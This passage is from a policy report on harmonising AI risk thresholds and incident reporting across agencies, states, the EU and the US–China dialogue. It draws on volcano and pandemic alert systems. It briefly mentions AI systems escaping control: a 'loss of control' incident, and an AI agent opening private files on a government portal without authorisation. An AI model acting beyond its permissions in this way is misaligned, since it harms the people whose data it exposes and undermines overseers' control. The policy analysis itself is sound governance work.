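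Fearnley, McGuire and colleagues (2012), in *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System*, studied the five observatories that had to adopt a standardised alert system, in Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii, Long Valley and Yellowstone. They found that social, political and economic factors had driven standardisation more than the scientific needs of each region. The observatories found the common system hard to apply because their volcanoes behaved differently and their warnings went to different kinds of users.

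The volcano alert level "Watch" illustrates the difficulty because it can mean either that a volcano is increasingly restless and may erupt, or that it is already erupting but poses little danger. Residents may want to prepare to leave in the first case and go to see the eruption in the second. A common AI level would have the same problem if it covered both models that had shown a dangerous ability and models in which testers couldn't rule one out.

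Shared labels did not produce a shared threshold either. In *Assigning a volcano alert level* (2013), which draws on interviews at the same observatories, Fearnley found that scientists considered the social risks of changing the level as well as the volcano's behaviour, so two observatories could use the same word for different degrees of danger. In *Volcano alert level systems* (2018), Fearnley and Beaven found that the levels alerted people to a developing situation, but that meetings, telephone calls and written updates were crucial for understanding it and deciding what to do.

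Separate volcano alert scales for the ground and the air prevented some of these problems. In early May 2018, Kilauea in Hawaii was at the highest level for the ground but only orange for aircraft, because its lava was destroying houses without putting much ash into the air. AI institutions could give one model two levels, one for use through the company's interface and another for downloadable weights.

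The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different problem with influenza in 2009. Its pandemic alert scale had six phases, and the upper ones depended on how far a virus had spread. Phase 6 required community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. The new H1N1 virus met that condition, and the WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, when there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries.

The declaration was correct, but most people who caught the virus had a mild illness. Many governments had written their pandemic plans with the much deadlier H5N1 bird flu in mind, and some had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. An international alert about the virus's spread therefore triggered national measures designed for a more severe disease.

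In *Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2014), Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the official review, criticised the WHO's pandemic phases as needlessly complex and regretted the lack of a consistent measure of severity. The WHO had already adopted simpler phases in 2013. It used them to describe the global situation, but advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

The volcano and influenza scales helped when people everywhere needed the same fact. They worked less well when one level had to stand for several facts, or when people in very different positions had to respond to it in the same way. Scoring AI models on hacking ability could cause the same problem. If several countries automatically banned models above some score, they would treat a model restricted to vetted hospitals the same as one anyone could download.

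### Where each route stands

Institutions have several ways to reconcile their AI alerts, and the table shows the status of each in early December 2026. None has yet produced a common threshold for model capabilities.

| Route | Who must agree | Position | Common threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of equivalent levels | The institutions it compares | Comparisons by researchers, which bind nobody | No |
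| Joint testing | Public institutes, and usually the developer | Several exercises completed | No |
| One incident report for several authorities | California's emergency office, once there is a suitable federal rule | The power exists, but there is no federal reporting law | Potentially, for incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | In force for signatories | No, each company sets its own levels |
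| US federal pre-emption | Congress and the president | A bill is in committee while one sponsor revises it | Potentially, for compute and incident reports |
| White House accord | Six companies | First milestones due on 31 December | No |
| Cooperation between laboratories | The laboratories | Under way | None announced |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Alert channel agreed, but not what would trigger an alert | No |

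### Equivalent levels and joint testing

A table of equivalent levels would show how different institutions' thresholds correspond, but basing it on their wording alone would be risky. In a discussion reported by the OECD, several participants found it difficult to translate between thresholds set at different levels of abstraction, such as a limit on risk and a limit on capability. The discussion also included warnings against applying the same standard to every field when the evidence differs, as it does between cybercrime, which is well established, and the newer risks of autonomous AI.

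A safer starting point would be models that both institutions have already judged. Suppose two agencies have assessed the same 20 models. Both flagged six as over their thresholds, the first agency alone flagged three, the second alone flagged one, and neither flagged the other ten. They agree on 16 of the 20, but they agree on only six of the ten models that at least one of them flagged, so the overall agreement is not enough to treat the thresholds as equivalent. The table should include these counts, and the agencies would have to update it whenever either changed its threshold.

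To collect such evidence, institutions have to test the same models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents and included tests for cyberattacks, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores.

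That was a sensible place to start, because changing the token budget or number of runs can change the verdict. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 went further by giving both governments the same set of results for a new model. But the network still depends on developers to supply closed models before release.

Under a 1981 OECD decision, member countries must accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. A similar agreement for AI would save developers from repeating tests for every government and let each government decide how much risk to tolerate, but more countries would then depend on the same test.

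### One report for several authorities

California's SB 53 already has a way to reduce duplicate incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by declaring that it intends to follow the federal rule and following it. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

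This requires very little agreement, because the federal government doesn't have to consult California, and California still judges federal rules against its own standard. The main obstacle is that there is no federal law on reporting AI incidents for California to designate. In principle, guidance such as the voluntary practices of October 2026 could qualify, but only if it was at least as strict as the state's own rule.

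The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, might provide a better match. Its definition of a critical safety incident is much like California's but drops some of the conditions. Under the bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of the model is enough, while California also requires death or injury to result. The Medicare incident therefore probably fell outside California's definition, but it might have counted as a loss of control under the bill.

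If Congress passed that definition with a deadline no longer than California's, the state could designate the federal law without having to give up any of its own, and developers could send one report instead of two.

### The EU Code as a reference

Other governments could use the EU's Code of Practice as a reference without adopting the AI Act. The Code lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. The signatory also gives the EU AI Office a report on each model.

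The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI standardises how companies explain their risk tiers, but two companies could both comply and still set different tiers. The shared format is still useful because another regulator could ask for the report that companies write under the Code instead of designing a new form. But a developer that hasn't signed the Code may not have a report in that format, and Meta declined to sign when the Code was published in July 2025.

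### American states and federal pre-emption

American states have come closest to a common threshold by copying one another. According to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York replaced its own definition of a frontier model with California's, and Illinois matched it. All three states now set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

New York's amendments of March 2026 gave developers one definition, but they also removed the state's provision on distilled models, which had closed a gap in the copied definition. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the national testing centre to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the copied threshold may soon cover far more models than intended.

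Federal pre-emption would let a national law override state rules. Supporters argue that companies have to follow too many different ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the Computer & Communications Industry Association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association's president, Matt Schruers, also warned that inconsistent rules could be particularly expensive for small businesses, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

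This argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier thresholds. The three state laws on frontier models are already very similar, and their heavier duties mostly don't apply to small businesses.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that created a task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some of them. Neither document is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. Congress has that power but has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove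 a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are its main sponsors, and the House referred it to committees on 23 July 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

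An earlier draft in June, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state law for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it overrode too much state law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, also objected to a three-year clause at a panel in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states deal with matters such as fraud and deepfakes.

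On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. This is the legal equivalent of a common floor, but somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law requires developers to report every loss of control within 15 days, while a state requires them to report only those that injure someone, but within 72 hours. The federal law covers more incidents, but the state law gets some of them reported sooner. A court could keep the stricter deadline for each type of incident. Developers would then have to report every loss of control within 15 days and those that injured someone within 72 hours, which is manageable if both authorities accept the same form.

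The bill would also reduce disagreement inside the federal government. According to a July summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one section would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could request a fast hearing where the government would have to justify the order. Officials might still be able to restrict a model on other grounds, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June.

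The bill will lapse when the new session begins in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, though divided government makes the outcome uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues note that states may act sooner, so Congress may have more state thresholds to reconcile by the time it agrees on its own (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

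### The White House accord and the laboratories

The six companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September agreed on who should check their controls, but not on what those people should measure. National Law Review notes that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, testing method or duty to publish the results. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, reports that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they may agree on a shared method later.

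On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and announced target dates. According to The Standard, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. By then, it should also announce a process for controls that stop its models from entering technical systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, it should have "minimum internal standards" for its controls and will aim to have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

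A company could meet every one of these dates without stating what test result would make it hold back a model. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could have six different minimums. Hiring the same auditor might narrow the differences, because it would probably test the companies in similar ways, but its mistakes would then affect all of them. The signatories could also get comparable results from different auditors if every auditor ran one common test alongside its own.

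The largest laboratories have also begun to cooperate directly. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together for several weeks by mid-September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared this to the aviation industry, where competitors have long worked together on safety.

Competition law may limit how far companies can coordinate, because an agreement between rivals to delay products can look like a cartel. A Senate proposal, reportedly included in a defence bill, would give a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. As described, the exemption would more clearly protect companies that exchange test results than companies that agree on a release threshold.

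Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would rather have one body set the standards. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that each had published a plan for a US-led body that would certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They also wanted outsiders to test models before release. They differed on how much power the government should have, and Amodei favoured a federal agency that could block a release.

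A single body would prevent conflicting verdicts, but it might also lose the benefit of having several bodies judge each model. In the earlier example, one body missed 20% of dangerous models, while a majority vote of three bodies missed about 10%. The new body could avoid this loss by setting the standard itself and having several independent laboratories test each model.

### The US–China dialogue

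The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They did not fully agree on what to call the subject of the dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, President Trump said President Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

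The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly which incidents they would report, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

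Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent later described a more specific agreement that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This agreement limits how armed forces may use AI regardless of the system's capabilities, so it does not provide a threshold for the alert channel.

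Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested two different triggers for reporting an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent opened private files on a Chinese government portal without causing further damage, as happened in Australia, Washington would have to report it under the first trigger but probably not under the second.

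The first trigger would give earlier warning, but a government might hesitate to admit every intrusion to a rival that could suspect espionage. The government would also have to learn of the incident before it could report it. Triolo said that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no such federal requirement, and companies report to state offices under the state laws, so the federal government could learn late of an incident it was supposed to report to Beijing.
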